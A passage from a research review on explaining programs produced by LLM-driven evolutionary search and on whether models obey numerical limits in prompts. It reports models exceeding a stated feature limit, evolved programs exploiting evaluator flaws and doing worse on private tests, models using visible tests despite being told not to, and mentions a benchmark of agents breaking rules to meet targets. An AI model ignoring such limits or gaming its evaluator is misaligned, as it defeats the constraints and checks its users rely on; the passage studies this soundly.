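This program was far longer than c14, so length was not the main obstacle in either case. Most of its code could be ignored, whereas each step of c14 affects the result. People could also study a pattern in the program's output without reading the code. For example, the researchers noticed that doubling $n$ doubled the d-invariant and added $n$. A packing heuristic has no comparable output. It makes thousands of choices about random items, and its advantage over BestFit is an average.

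The choice of score also mattered. Earlier in the run, AlphaEvolve had produced programs that reversed binary digits, but they performed so badly on other values of $n$ that none became an ancestor of the final program. Ellenberg and colleagues point out that a slightly different score would have rewarded these programs immediately. The researchers also had some luck, because they had already found the two permutations for eight objects by other means, without noticing the binary pattern.

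Mathematical problems do not always allow such an explanation. FunSearch's record cap set, the set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions that Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention, also comes from a short program. They simplified the code by hand and obtained an explicit description of the set, which uses a kind of mirror symmetry between positions in a vector. Ellenberg, who worked on both projects, writes with his co-authors that they still have no satisfying account of why this set is so large, and that there may not be one. They suspect it is no coincidence that the hypercube program was interpretable, greatly improved on the previous record and led to a proof for all sizes.

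### Evolved algorithms for learning games

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to improve algorithms that learn games such as poker. One family of these, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), plays against itself for many rounds. An action's regret is how much better it would have done than the current strategy. In each situation, CFR adds up the regret for every action over the rounds and favours the actions with high totals. Its final strategy is an average of the strategies from all rounds.

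The evolved version, VAD-CFR, was scored on four small games by how much an opponent could gain against its answer after 1,000 rounds. Across 11 games, it matched or beat the best earlier algorithms in ten. Li and colleagues describe three changes from the usual design:

| Mechanism | What it does | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive discounting | reduces old regrets by an amount that depends on how unstable play is | unstable early play should be forgotten faster |
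| Boosting | multiplies new positive regrets by 1.1 | good actions take effect without delay |
| Late averaging | ignores all strategies before round 500 and gives later ones unequal weights | noise from early rounds stays out of the answer |

They call all three mechanisms "non-intuitive", so they use the word even for a mechanism that can be explained but that people would have been unlikely to think of. They also use it for the algorithm's method of projecting regrets ahead. Another variant, AOD-CFR, came from an earlier trial and uses more conventional mechanisms, with competitive results.

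These explanations fit the code to different degrees. In the condensed listing of VAD-CFR, the algorithm multiplies old positive regrets by $(t/(t+1))^{\alpha}$ in round $t$, and $\alpha$ falls from 1.5 to 1 as play becomes less stable. In round 10, the factor is 0.87 when play is calm and 0.91 when it is most unstable. The algorithm would therefore forget positive regrets more slowly in unstable periods, although the explanation is that it forgets them faster. The explanation would be correct with the discount from an older algorithm, DCFR, which is $t^{\alpha}/(t^{\alpha}+1)$, so the mistake may be in the condensed listing and not in the algorithm. It still shows how easily people can accept a plausible explanation of readable code without checking it.

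The cut-off at round 500 may also suit only runs of 1,000 rounds, although the reason for leaving out early rounds may hold in general. Li and colleagues note that the language model didn't know the evaluator would stop at round 1,000. But the search kept the programs that scored best at that round, so selection could still favour a cut-off suited to that length.

Li and colleagues also evolved a second type of algorithm, which builds up a collection of strategies by repeatedly adding the best reply to a mixture of them. The evolved rule for choosing the mixture, SHOR-PSRO, is easier to follow because it blends two familiar methods, a cautious one based on regret and one that favours whichever strategies are currently doing best. The weight of the second method falls from 30% to 5% during training, which they explain as a gradual shift from quick gains to a reliable final strategy. They think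 this blend is probably why the algorithm is fast.

These algorithms were easier to explain than c14 because they grew out of well-understood ones. Each change affects a part with a known purpose, such as discounting or averaging, so a reader at least knows what the change is for. They are harder to explain than the hypercube program because they contain many fixed numbers whose effects combine over hundreds of rounds, and nobody can find a pattern in them that proves they work. To learn which mechanisms matter, researchers have to remove them one at a time and measure how much performance drops.

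A search can be set up to make this kind of test easier. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) evolve general search methods separately from knowledge about particular games, because a mediocre search method can look good when paired with accurate knowledge of a game. They therefore compare each new search method with a fixed, well-known one that uses the same game knowledge. The difference in results shows what the search method contributes, even if its formula is as hard to read as c14's.

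## Can the search record or the model's own account show why a program took its form?

Herrmann and Pallez had to find c14's threshold by experiment because the formula does not show it. But a search also records every version it tried, and the model often describes its ideas in words as it writes the code. Either might explain a program's form when the code alone does not.

Someone who asks "Why is this line here?" may want a description of the code, the reason for an edit, or the cause of a gain in score. Pelleriti and colleagues show an edit to a C++ program that ranks the cells of a grid by how much dirt they hold. The parent program sorted all the cells and then picked one from the top fifth. The child uses a partial sort, which finds the top fifth without putting the other cells in order. This comparison describes the code, while the reason for the edit was presumably to save time.

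The cause of the gain is less obvious. The score rose by about $9.2 \times 10^{18}$, which is close to the largest number a signed 64-bit integer can hold. Programmers often use that maximum to mark an invalid result, so the parent had probably failed. If it had run out of time, the partial sort may have fixed the problem, but the same edit also cut a limit on repeated attempts from 500 to 200, which would save time too. The description and the reason could both be correct even if the partial sort contributed nothing to the score.

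### Tracing a line to the edit that added it

This edit comes from EvoTrace, a collection of 121 complete search records. The runs used four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical problems in Python, such as circle packing, and the other ten are C++ problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. Each run had 100 iterations, and the runs produced 10,672 different programs in total. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can return to any point in a run, change something and rerun the model or the evaluator.

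With such a record, a reader can usually find where a line came from quickly. The median lineage from the starting program to the final best one had six steps for the mathematical problems and four for the contests. A typical run produced about 100 programs, so more than nine in ten were not ancestors of the final program, and the reader can ignore most of the run. But if the model copied a line from another program in its prompt, the reader has to check the stored prompts as well as the parents to find its source.

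Deleted lines also come back. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that edits added were ones the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues describe these as exact copies, but according to their appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, comments or spacing. The share grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

One example is the cooling rate in a program that uses simulated annealing, a search method that accepts many bad moves at first and fewer as a "temperature" falls. An edit changed the rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. The old line returned four iterations later, disappeared after another four, and returned again five iterations after that. Several edits could therefore equally be said to have introduced the line. Its return also doesn't show that 0.99992 was better, since other lines may have changed at the same time.

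The format of the model's replies affected how often numbers changed back and forth. On one contest problem, lines that matched a deleted line except for their numbers made up 20% of the changed code when DeepSeek's reasoning model returned a list of edits, but 2% when it returned whole programs. So some changes that look like the model repeatedly reconsidering a constant may have little to do with the problem.

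The mathematical programs also accumulated constants faster than lines. In the median case, the best program at the end of a run was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.70 times as many constants. For the contest programs, both ratios were about 1.0, although they too went through repeated deletion and replacement of code.

### Which kinds of edit raised the score

To find out what the edits did, Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model assign one or more of nine labels to each.

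| Label | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | changes numbers or settings only |
| Local refinement | adjusts a routine without changing its role |
| Architectural change | replaces a core part with a different approach |
| Composition | adds a new part beside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | computes the same result at lower cost |
| Bug fix | corrects a mistake |
| Pruning | removes a part |
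| Refactor | reorganises code without changing its behaviour |
| External dependency | adds or removes an outside library |

One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's choices and picked exactly the same set of labels in 74.5% of cases. Tuning was the most common label, but other kinds of edit were more likely to raise the score. The odds that an edit raised the score were 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits as for edits without that label, and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes. The highest ratio, 3.58, was for external dependencies, but it is based on only 104 edits, and this was the only label on which the model and the researcher did not agree well.

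These ratios do not show what caused a particular gain. About two-thirds of the edits have more than one label, so a new component often comes with new settings. Even a single label can mislead. One edit labelled only as a refactor moved a type definition earlier in a C++ file, and the score rose by 9,248 points. Reordering definitions cannot improve an algorithm, but C++ code has to define a type before using it in certain ways. The parent program therefore probably did not compile, and the points probably came from an existing algorithm that the edit allowed to run for the first time.

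A real gain on the evaluator's cases may also disappear on other cases. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of system and contest problem on AtCoder's private tests. In nine, the final program did worse than the starting program, although its public score had risen. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. The search record can correctly show that a line survived because it raised the public score, even if that line makes the program worse at the actual task.

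### Running the same prompt again

If a prompt made a particular edit almost inevitable, the prompt would largely explain that edit. EvoReplay makes this testable. Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 notable programs, most of which had set a new best score in their run, and gave a model each program's original prompt ten more times.

The replies almost always ran and passed the evaluator's checks, but the median rate of exact matches was zero. The median score was 76% of the original program's. The researchers conclude that the prompt broadly reproduces the gain in score, but not the program itself.

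Only the second half of that conclusion is well supported. A ratio of total scores is a poor measure of gains, because in many cases the parent already had most of the score. If a parent scores 0.90 and its child 1.00, a replay that scores 0.76 is worse than the parent and has recovered none of the gain. In one published example, the replays reached 0.96 of the original score, and the researchers describe the pattern as a return to the parent. In another, a circle-packing program, the replays matched the original score almost exactly.

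A line is often one of many that the model could have written at that point. The prompt may explain why the model tried a certain kind of change. Rerunning the prompt without one item, such as an earlier program or an error message, would show whether that item mattered. But there may be no better explanation for the line's exact form than chance followed by selection.

### Tuning an earlier program

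Another of the tests asks how much of a run's progress needed new code at all. Pelleriti and colleagues split a program into a structure $s$ and a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$. They keep the structure of an intermediate program, $s_0$, and search for the numbers that give it the highest score:

$$f^\star_{\mathrm{BO}}(s_0) = \max_{\theta} f(s_0(\theta)), \qquad \Delta(s_0) = f^\star_{\mathrm{evo}} - f^\star_{\mathrm{BO}}(s_0).$$

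Here $f^\star_{\mathrm{evo}}$ is the best score of the whole evolutionary run. If the gap $\Delta$ is large, later structural changes probably mattered. If it is zero or negative, tuning the earlier program would have been enough.

A language model first chose up to eight numbers to tune in each program and a range for each number. It left out constants that are part of the problem, such as the number of circles. The researchers then tried only 24 sets of values per program. They picked the first eight at random and the rest by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the earlier results to choose what to try next.

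Tuning improved 22 of 36 intermediate programs, left eight unchanged and lowered the scores of six. Scores can fall because the 24 settings may not include the original one. For 15 programs, the researchers also compared the tuned score with the run's final best, and tuning matched or beat it in 13. In the most extreme case, on the Heilbronn problem, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program from the same run gave 0.886.

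Suppose a reader asks why the final program has a clean-up stage that first appeared in iteration 80. If a tuned program from iteration 40 scores just as well without it, the stage was not necessary for reaching that score. It may still be necessary in the final program, because other parts may have come to depend on it. The tuning test compares the scores of two different programs, so it does not show which parts of the final program contribute to its score.

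### Inspecting thousands of programs

Few users analyse their runs this closely. An AlphaEvolve run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. Bäuerle and colleagues spent nine months working with mathematicians and machine-learning researchers inside Google to develop an interface for such runs. The 11 mathematicians in their study then used it.

The main screen shows the best score over time and how many new best programs the run is still finding. Below that, users can switch between a written overview of the run, a tree of parent and child programs, and a table sortable by score.

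During the first day, the mathematicians mostly checked that the run was working. After that, they checked about once a day or less, using the score curve and the constructed objects to judge whether it was making real progress. The machine-written summaries of programs were vague, but they helped users decide which programs to examine more closely.

Some of the mathematicians' questions were about causes. One could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Another let a run continue to see whether simpler solutions would appear. A score curve cannot settle either question, although a pattern that persists across several programs makes luck a less likely explanation.

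The record of one run may also leave out part of a program's history. Users changed their evaluators and problem statements many times, and often restarted with a modified version. They soon had dozens of similar experiments and found it hard to remember how they differed, and one asked for a tree of the modifications. If someone starts an experiment with a program from an earlier one, as Ellenberg and colleagues did with FunSearch, the new record omits the program's earlier development, and the score that originally favoured a line may no longer be in use.

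*EvoMaestro* focuses on the ideas behind the programs. Its designers first interviewed eight engineers and graduate students about ShinkaEvolve's existing interface. One said the interface offered plenty of information but none that helped him understand the run. An experienced user on the design team regularly pasted programs into ChatGPT and asked what the idea was.

The new interface arranges programs in rings by generation and marks those that score at least 15% higher than their parent. Clicking a program highlights its lineage and shows the model's description of the edit. Users can compare two programs side by side or ask a chatbot to explain them, and the chatbot can attach notes to individual lines. Users can also suggest a change, merge two programs or stop a program from having further offspring.

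By default, a map groups programs by the model's descriptions and reasoning, so two programs with the same idea can appear together even if their code looks different. But an inaccurate description puts a program in the wrong place. Users can switch to a map based on the code, and a program that moves to a different group may be worth checking.

Twelve people tried both interfaces on runs of about 50 programs. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well they could understand the run at an average of 6.20 with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with ShinkaEvolve's interface. Median workload was 3.08 with EvoMaestro and 4.25 with ShinkaEvolve's interface. The chatbot was the most popular feature, with an average rating of 6.42. The tasks included describing the main strategies and finding programs that exploited the evaluator, but the published results are ratings and interviews, which do not show how often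 participants were right. Participants rated their own success about equally with both interfaces. The designers warn that the generated explanations may be plausible but wrong.

A longer trial shows how measurements can supplement explanations. The experienced user from the design team spent about 16 hours over seven days on a network-routing problem in which each program had 50 seconds to run. The written overview made him wonder whether the best programs used all of that time, so he checked their recorded running times, which, unlike a summary, were direct evidence of what the programs did. The longest was 20 seconds. He then told the model to make the programs keep searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. The gain supports his diagnosis but does not prove it, since the model could have changed other things in the same rewrite.

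### Thoughts before code and descriptions after it

EoH includes its plain-language "thoughts" in later prompts along with the code, so they influence the search as well as inform readers. The model writes each thought before the code, as a plan, and nothing checks that the code follows it. Only the code is scored, so if the model plans to penalise medium-sized gaps but writes a formula that does something else and happens to score well, the search keeps both the formula and the inaccurate thought.

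Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Comprehensive Exploration in LLM-Based Automatic Heuristic Design*, tried to prevent this mismatch. Their system, MCTS-AHD, keeps all its heuristics in a tree so it can return to a weak one later. For each rewrite, the model first writes the code and then, in a separate call, describes the finished code in at most three sentences.

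Zheng and colleagues tested this step by removing it. Without it, routes for travelling salesperson problems with 50 cities were on average 11.64% longer than the shortest possible route, up from 10.66%. On a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, the gap to the best possible solution barely changed, from 0.059% to 0.061%. Descriptions written after the code may therefore be more useful to the search, at least on the first problem, but these scores do not measure whether the descriptions are also more accurate.

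A plan written before the code can record what the model was trying to do, including an idea it failed to carry out. A description written afterwards is more likely to match the code, but the code rarely shows why the model chose it over an alternative. A system that stored both could at least flag cases where the two differ.

*EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) uses a language model to explain job-scheduling rules that classical genetic programming evolved. Random edits produced those rules, so the model has no earlier intention to recover and can only interpret the finished formula, much as a human reader would.

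*Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) goes further than EoH and evolves the ideas themselves. The search keeps a population of written principles, has the model turn each into code, and uses the code's score to decide which principles survive. With one evolutionary method, on travelling salesperson problems of 500 to 1,000 cities, the excess route length was 0.96% when evolving principles and 1.43% when evolving code directly. On problems with 100 to 200 cities there was almost no difference.

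A principle that survives this kind of selection has some claim to explain the score, but the score still comes from one particular program. Nguyen and colleagues define a quantity that captures the problem. Let $\theta$ be a program, $\kappa(\theta)$ the principle behind it, $g$ the step that turns a principle into a standard program, and $L$ the average loss on new cases. Then

$$\delta = \sup_{\theta}\big[L\big(g(\kappa(\theta))\big) - L(\theta)\big]$$

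is the most that performance can suffer when the standard program for a principle replaces another program based on it. If $\delta$ is small, the principle accounts for most of the performance. If it is large, details that the principle leaves out are doing much of the work.

A practical check is therefore to have a model write ten programs from the same thought and compare their scores. A thought explains much less if it works only with one exact set of constants. Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold rule for bin packing would probably pass a version of this check, because many neighbouring pairs of thresholds did about equally well.

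### Summaries of altered code

Even a description written after the code can be wrong. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026) had a model explain a program in plain English, changed the program's behaviour by hand, and asked for a new explanation in a fresh session. The changes included removing a statement, altering a number and reversing a comparison. The model passed if a person comparing the two explanations could tell what had changed.

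| Programs | Model | Changes visible in the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Single function | GPT-4 | 76.5% |
| Single class | GPT-4 | 33.3% |
| Several classes | GPT-4 | 28.4% |
| Several classes with parallel threads | GPT-4 | 17.3% |
| Short programs written by people | GPT-4 | 49.3% |
| Short programs written by people | GPT-5.2 | 85.3% |

The first four rows cover 324 changes to 12 programs that GPT-4 had helped to write. (A class is a unit that groups data with the functions that use it.) The last two rows cover the same 150 changes to 50 programs. Some explanations failed only because they were so general that they fitted both the original and the changed program. In other cases, the model described the standard algorithm instead of the code it was given. For example, the researchers changed a function that returned the smallest element of a heap, a data structure that keeps the smallest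 element first, so that it returned the last element. GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. They also deleted the line that advances a counter in a sorting program, and the explanation still included that step.

Labels in the code also misled the model. One function printed customers' names and the money in their wallets. The researchers changed the function to print the contents of the customers' shopping carts but left the word "Wallet" in the output text, and GPT-4 still described it as printing wallet balances.

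GPT-5.2 did much better but still missed 22 of the 150 changes, 12 of them changes to statements. Newer models may miss fewer, but Khatib and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 only on short programs, mostly single functions. Many evolved programs are far longer, and GPT-4 did much worse on more complex programs.

Evolved code is also likely to lead to this kind of error. It often consists of a familiar algorithm with an unusual change, and the change may be the reason for its high score. An explanation of the familiar algorithm would sound right but omit that change. A model could also detect the change and wrongly report it as a bug. When GPT-5.2 detected a change in this experiment, it described the code as wrong in more than 48% of cases. That was often fair, since the researchers had altered working programs. In an evolved program, however, the change might be useful, and a person who trusted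 the report might remove it.

### Deleting a component and running the program again

An accurate summary would still not show what caused a gain in score. The direct test is to remove a component and rerun the evaluator with everything else unchanged. This may mean deleting a stage, replacing a formula with a constant or restoring the parent's version of a line. The program has to remain valid, because otherwise the test shows only that broken code scores badly. If the program makes random choices, both versions should run many times with the same set of random seeds.

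One edit in EvoTrace shows why components need separate tests. It removed the last stage of a program for the Heilbronn problem and also changed the number of restarts, the length of each search, the starting temperature and the cooling rate. The score rose by 0.067. The obvious summary is that the last stage was harmful, but the new settings could have produced the whole gain. Two extra programs would separate the effects, one with only the deletion and one with only the new settings. Suppose that the parent scored 0.400 and the tests gave these results:

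| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Last stage kept | 0.400 | 0.460 |
| Last stage removed | 0.410 | 0.467 |

Removing the stage would then add 0.010 with the old settings and 0.007 with the new ones, and most of the gain would come from the settings. The two effects do not add up exactly to 0.067 because each depends slightly on the other.

Testing one component at a time can fail when two do the same job. In the program that ranks grid cells, for example, the partial sort and the lower limit on attempts might each be enough to keep the program within its time limit. Undoing either change alone would then leave the score about the same, so both would look useless, but undoing both would make the program fail again. With ten components there are ten single deletions but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so in practice researchers have to choose which combinations to test. The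 short lineages help because the four to six edits that led to the final program are natural units to undo.

The result of deleting a component also depends on the evaluator. If the component exploits a flaw in the evaluator, deleting it lowers the score, so it looks essential. The test should therefore include new cases and, if someone has found a flaw, a corrected evaluator. For the nine contest programs that got worse on the private tests, deleting components and rerunning those tests could identify which additions made the programs worse.

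Deleting a component can show that it matters, but not how it works or why the model wrote it. If c14 did much worse without the line that subtracts each bin's score from the next, a reader would know that the line matters but would need further experiments to learn that the rule avoids medium-sized gaps. The test result also doesn't depend on the model's stated reason for an edit, which may be poor even if the edit is useful, or good even if it is useless.

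Pelleriti and colleagues say that EvoReplay supports experiments that remove components, but their published results come from replaying prompts and tuning constants. A search already has most of what these removal experiments need, including the evaluator. Testing each of ten components once takes ten evaluations, plus repeats if the scores are noisy, compared with about 100 for a typical run in EvoTrace.

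## Do models keep to numerical limits stated in the prompt?

Explaining a finished program can take days, so asking for a small one from the start would save time. A person can write "change at most 10% of the code" or "use no more than 40 lines" into the prompt. This is a prompt constraint, so nothing forces the model to comply. Numerical limits are the easiest kind to test because a script can count lines.

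### Asking for a change of 2% to 40%

Yin and colleagues tested numerical limits with LLaMEA in 2024. The usual instruction in LLaMEA is to refine or redesign the algorithm, with no set amount of change. They instead asked the model to change 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the code, and wrote five versions of the request, each adding something to the one before.

| Prompt | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | asks the model to change only x% of the code |
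| 2 | calls this rate a mandatory requirement |
| 3 | forbids changing more or less than the rate |
| 4 | explains the rate with a 100-line program, in which only x lines may change |
| 5 | gives the line count of the actual program and the number of lines that may change |

They also had ChatGPT write three prompts for each of the two models they tested, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They ran each combination of model, prompt and rate three times.

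To measure compliance, they compared the share of code that each rewrite changed, $d_j$, with the requested share $r$. The error over a run of $N$ programs is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left(\ln\frac{d_j}{r}\right)^2.$$

The sum starts at the second program because the first has no parent. The logarithm makes the error depend on the ratio of the actual change to the requested change. If the prompt asks for 10%, changes of 20% and 5% each add $(\ln 2)^2 \approx 0.48$. A change of 40% when the prompt asks for 2% adds about 9. The researchers combined the errors for the five rates and gave small rates the most weight because they planned to request small changes most often. With the settings of their later runs, the 2% request has about 72% of the weight.

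GPT-3.5-turbo made large changes regardless of the requested rate, and stricter prompts did not help. Its best handwritten prompt was the second. GPT-4o came closer to the requested rate as the prompts grew more specific, especially at 2%, 5% and 10%, and did best with the fifth. That prompt converts the percentage into a number of lines, which may be why it worked. It also rounds down, so a request to change 2% of a 40-line program allows no changed lines.

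In a second experiment, the search drew a new rate at random for every rewrite. The probability of specifying $k$ changed lines was proportional to $k^{-1.5}$, with $k$ limited to half the lines in the program. For a 100-line program, this gives a 43% chance of specifying one changed line and about a 14% chance of specifying more than ten. Theory and experiments on classical evolutionary algorithms suggest that mixing small and large changes in this way helps a search, because the rare large changes let it escape local optima.

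Over five runs, GPT-4o with the handwritten prompt found better algorithms than LLaMEA had with its usual instruction. The best prompt written by ChatGPT made no difference or was slightly worse, and both GPT-3.5-turbo versions did slightly worse than the usual instruction. The gain with GPT-4o is weak evidence that controlling the size of changes helps, because the comparison runs came from the original LLaMEA study and may have differed in other ways.

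A limit on how much each rewrite can lengthen a program would not keep the program short, even if the model always followed it, because the limit applies to each rewrite separately. If every accepted rewrite adds 10% to the length, a 100-line program grows to about 670 lines after 20 rewrites.

*Optimizing Photonic Structures with Large Language Model Driven Algorithm Discovery* (Yin and Bäck, 2025), a follow-up on algorithms for designing layered optical materials, used GPT-4o with a version of the fifth prompt but did not measure compliance again. The printed prompt sets the number of lines that may change to the smaller of 1 and x% of the program. For a 200-line program and a rate of 10%, it would require a 10% change, or 20 lines, but allow only one line to change. The researchers probably meant the larger number, and the error may be only in the printed version. If the model received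 it, no rewrite could have met both demands.

### "Use up to 3 features"

The clearest case of a broken limit in LLM-driven program evolution comes from Seleznyov and colleagues, who evolved programs to detect false claims made by language models. Each program receives internal signals from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, such as the probability it gives to each token of a claim. The program returns one number, which is higher when the claim is judged more likely to be false. The search usually started from Sequence Probability, a standard method that uses only the probability of the whole claim.

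The evaluator scored programs by ROC-AUC on claims from one dataset, PopQA. ROC-AUC is the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher number than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 50%. To favour simple programs, the researchers wrote "Use up to 3 features" into the prompt. They made 20 runs with Gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 10 with five Claude models. Most runs had 500 rounds, each producing two new programs.

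Gpt-oss-120B kept to the limit on features, while the Claude models usually used 10 to 30. One of gpt-oss-120B's better programs gives more weight to the probabilities of later tokens. The Claude models' best program is a weighted sum of 36 features.

The researchers then tested selected programs on nine datasets: the test portion of PopQA and eight that the search had not used. On average, the evolved programs from both groups beat the existing methods, and the Claude programs did best. The best evolved programs were significantly better than Sequence Probability, the strongest existing method, on six datasets and tied with it on one.

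Seleznyov and colleagues compared each program's length in lines with its score on the PopQA test cases. Longer programs consistently scored better in runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but not with the newer Opus 4.6. In one Opus 4.6 run they examined closely, scores clustered around 70% and 50% regardless of length. They suspect that Opus 4.6 proposed less varied programs, but did not test this.

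The advantage did not carry over to selective prediction, a task in which a system withholds the answers it is least sure of. On a scale where random choices score 0 and ideal ones 100, Sequence Probability scored 54.4. Five of the Claude programs scored between 53.7 and 54.5, and eight Gpt-oss programs between 50.4 and 54.4. The programs with many features lost less than most of the small ones, but neither group improved much on Sequence Probability. Programs evolved on selective prediction itself matched or slightly exceeded existing methods.

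Adding expert knowledge to the prompt did not help either. In a separate comparison with Gpt-oss-120B, the PopQA score was 78.7% without it and 76.8% with it. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may be due to chance. Yin and Bäck tried a similar addition, with descriptions of the physics and advice on suitable algorithms. It improved the results on two optical problems and worsened them on a third, even when all runs started from the same program. Yin and Bäck suggest that a long, detailed prompt can narrow the search too early.

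### Did the limit have any effect?

Seleznyov and colleagues report no run without the limit, so their results cannot show how it affected the programs. Gpt-oss-120B might have written programs with three features anyway. The Claude models exceeded the limit, but they might have used 60 features without it, in which case it still had a large effect.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026), a study of bug fixing, shows why such a comparison matters. Zhu, Lim and Kan put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. They asked models to fix each function, with and without the words "keep as much of the original code as possible". They measured excess editing as the share of tokens that a model changed minus the share that the smallest repair changes. The instruction reduced excess editing from 0.195 to 0.131 on average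 and lowered it in all 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

The size of the effect depended on the model. The instruction nearly halved the excess for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, from 0.299 to 0.159, but barely changed it for Claude Opus 4.7, because that model's edits were already small. Someone who saw only the runs with the instruction would have thought Opus 4.7 followed it best. Likewise, the instruction about three features may have had little effect on Gpt-oss-120B.

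The better results of the Claude programs do not show that breaking the limit helped, because the two groups came from different models, and a stronger model may choose better features however many it uses. The researchers also selected the programs differently. They took the three best from each Claude run by validation score, but chose 16 varied Gpt-oss programs by hand because many of the top ones were near-duplicates. To separate these effects, they would need Claude programs that use at most three features and Gpt-oss runs without the limit.

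It is also unclear what counts as a feature, since the study gives no counting procedure. A program that uses the average, minimum and spread of the token probabilities has three features if each calculated quantity counts, but one if each kind of input does. A program that multiplies token probabilities by weights for position could have one feature or two. Seleznyov and colleagues describe the Gpt-oss programs as having at most three "conceptually distinct" features, which may be a more lenient way of counting than the one that gave 36 for the best Claude program. The gap between 3 and 36 is probably too large for counting methods alone to explain, but the instruction could reasonably be interpreted as a limit on kinds of input.

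Other limits are less ambiguous. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark for coding instructions, includes a limit on the number of branches in each function. The prompt lists what qualifies as a branch, including "if" and "else" statements and "for" loops, and a standard code checker counts them.

### How selection can reward a broken limit

In the search by Seleznyov and colleagues, a program's score depended only on how well it detected false claims. A program with 12 features received no penalty for breaking the limit, and if the extra features raised its score, the search was more likely to reuse it in later prompts. Each new prompt included one to four earlier programs, which the search, like FunSearch, drew with probability proportional to $\exp(s/T)$, where $s$ is the score and $T$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.02, for example, the search would draw a 12-feature program that scores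 0.80 $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times as often as a three-feature program that scores 0.77.

A model that usually complies can still produce a final program that breaks the limit, if rewrites that break it are more likely to beat the current best program. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rewrites break the limit, and that 10% of those beat the current best program, compared with 1% of the other 950. That gives an average of 5 improvements that break the limit and 9.5 that keep to it, so about 34% of the improvements break the limit even though only 5% of the rewrites do.

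Once a program exceeds a limit on features, its descendants also tend to exceed it. If the prompt allows three features and a parent has 12, a child that makes a small change will still have about 12. Returning to three would mean deleting nine features that may all raise the score. The prompt also becomes contradictory, since it sets a limit of three features but includes a successful program with 12. A limit on the size of each change is different because each change is measured against the latest program. If one rewrite changes 40% of the code when the prompt allows 10%, the next can still stay within the limit.

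Program evolution can produce programs that break a numerical limit without the model intending to break it. Occasional careless rewrites are enough, because selection keeps the ones that score well. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) examines a different problem, in which an agent understands a rule and breaks it to do better on a performance target.

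A model can also tailor its output to the score if the prompt shows how success will be measured. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), models wrote more correct programs when they could see the tests, and much of this improvement remained when the prompt included an instruction not to use them.

It is uncertain how much selection contributed to the Claude models exceeding the feature limit. Selection is a plausible cause for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, whose longer programs tended to score better, but a less plausible one for Opus 4.6. The first round of each run could help to settle the question, because the prompt then contains only the starting program and selection has not yet acted. If the models already wrote programs with ten features in that round, they broke the limit without selection. If the number of features rose gradually over later rounds, selection probably contributed. Seleznyov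 and colleagues do not report feature counts for these early programs.

### Newer models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether the newest models keep to numerical limits during an evolutionary search. Zhang and colleagues obtained much shorter programs with a length limit in the prompt, but they combined it with a selection rule that favours short code. Gurkan and colleagues compared 50 wordings of a mutation request, but none set a numerical limit. The closest evidence on recent models comes from ordinary coding and writing tasks.

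*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 358 tasks in real software projects, with 2,836 constraints in total. Of these, 84 limit the number of changed lines, as in "Keep the total diff under 50 lines". Across seven models, agents met 66.6% of the constraints in the category that includes both these limits and restrictions on which files an agent may touch. The best system, based on Claude Opus 4.8, met 70.1% of all constraints but passed every check on only 19.0% of tasks. It solved 43.6% of the tasks, so in at least 24.6% of all tasks it solved the problem but failed a check. Running only the project's tests would not have revealed these failures.

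Exact numbers seem especially hard for models to follow. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on software projects that a user extends over several requests. Its numerical constraints include a range of 200 to 500 lines per file, exactly four comment lines per file, and caps on nesting and cyclomatic complexity. Success on these constraints was very low, while agents almost always followed simple rules about where to put files.

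Compliance with constraints of all kinds also fell during sessions. Between the first two requests and the ninth and tenth, it fell from 82.4% to 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 81.6% to 58.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This decline may matter less in program evolution, where each rewrite can start from a fresh prompt that repeats the limit.

Some recent models reliably follow a length limit, at least in prose. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of planning skills, models wrote briefs with a 3,000-word limit.

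| Model | Average length in words | Briefs over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,034 | 17 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
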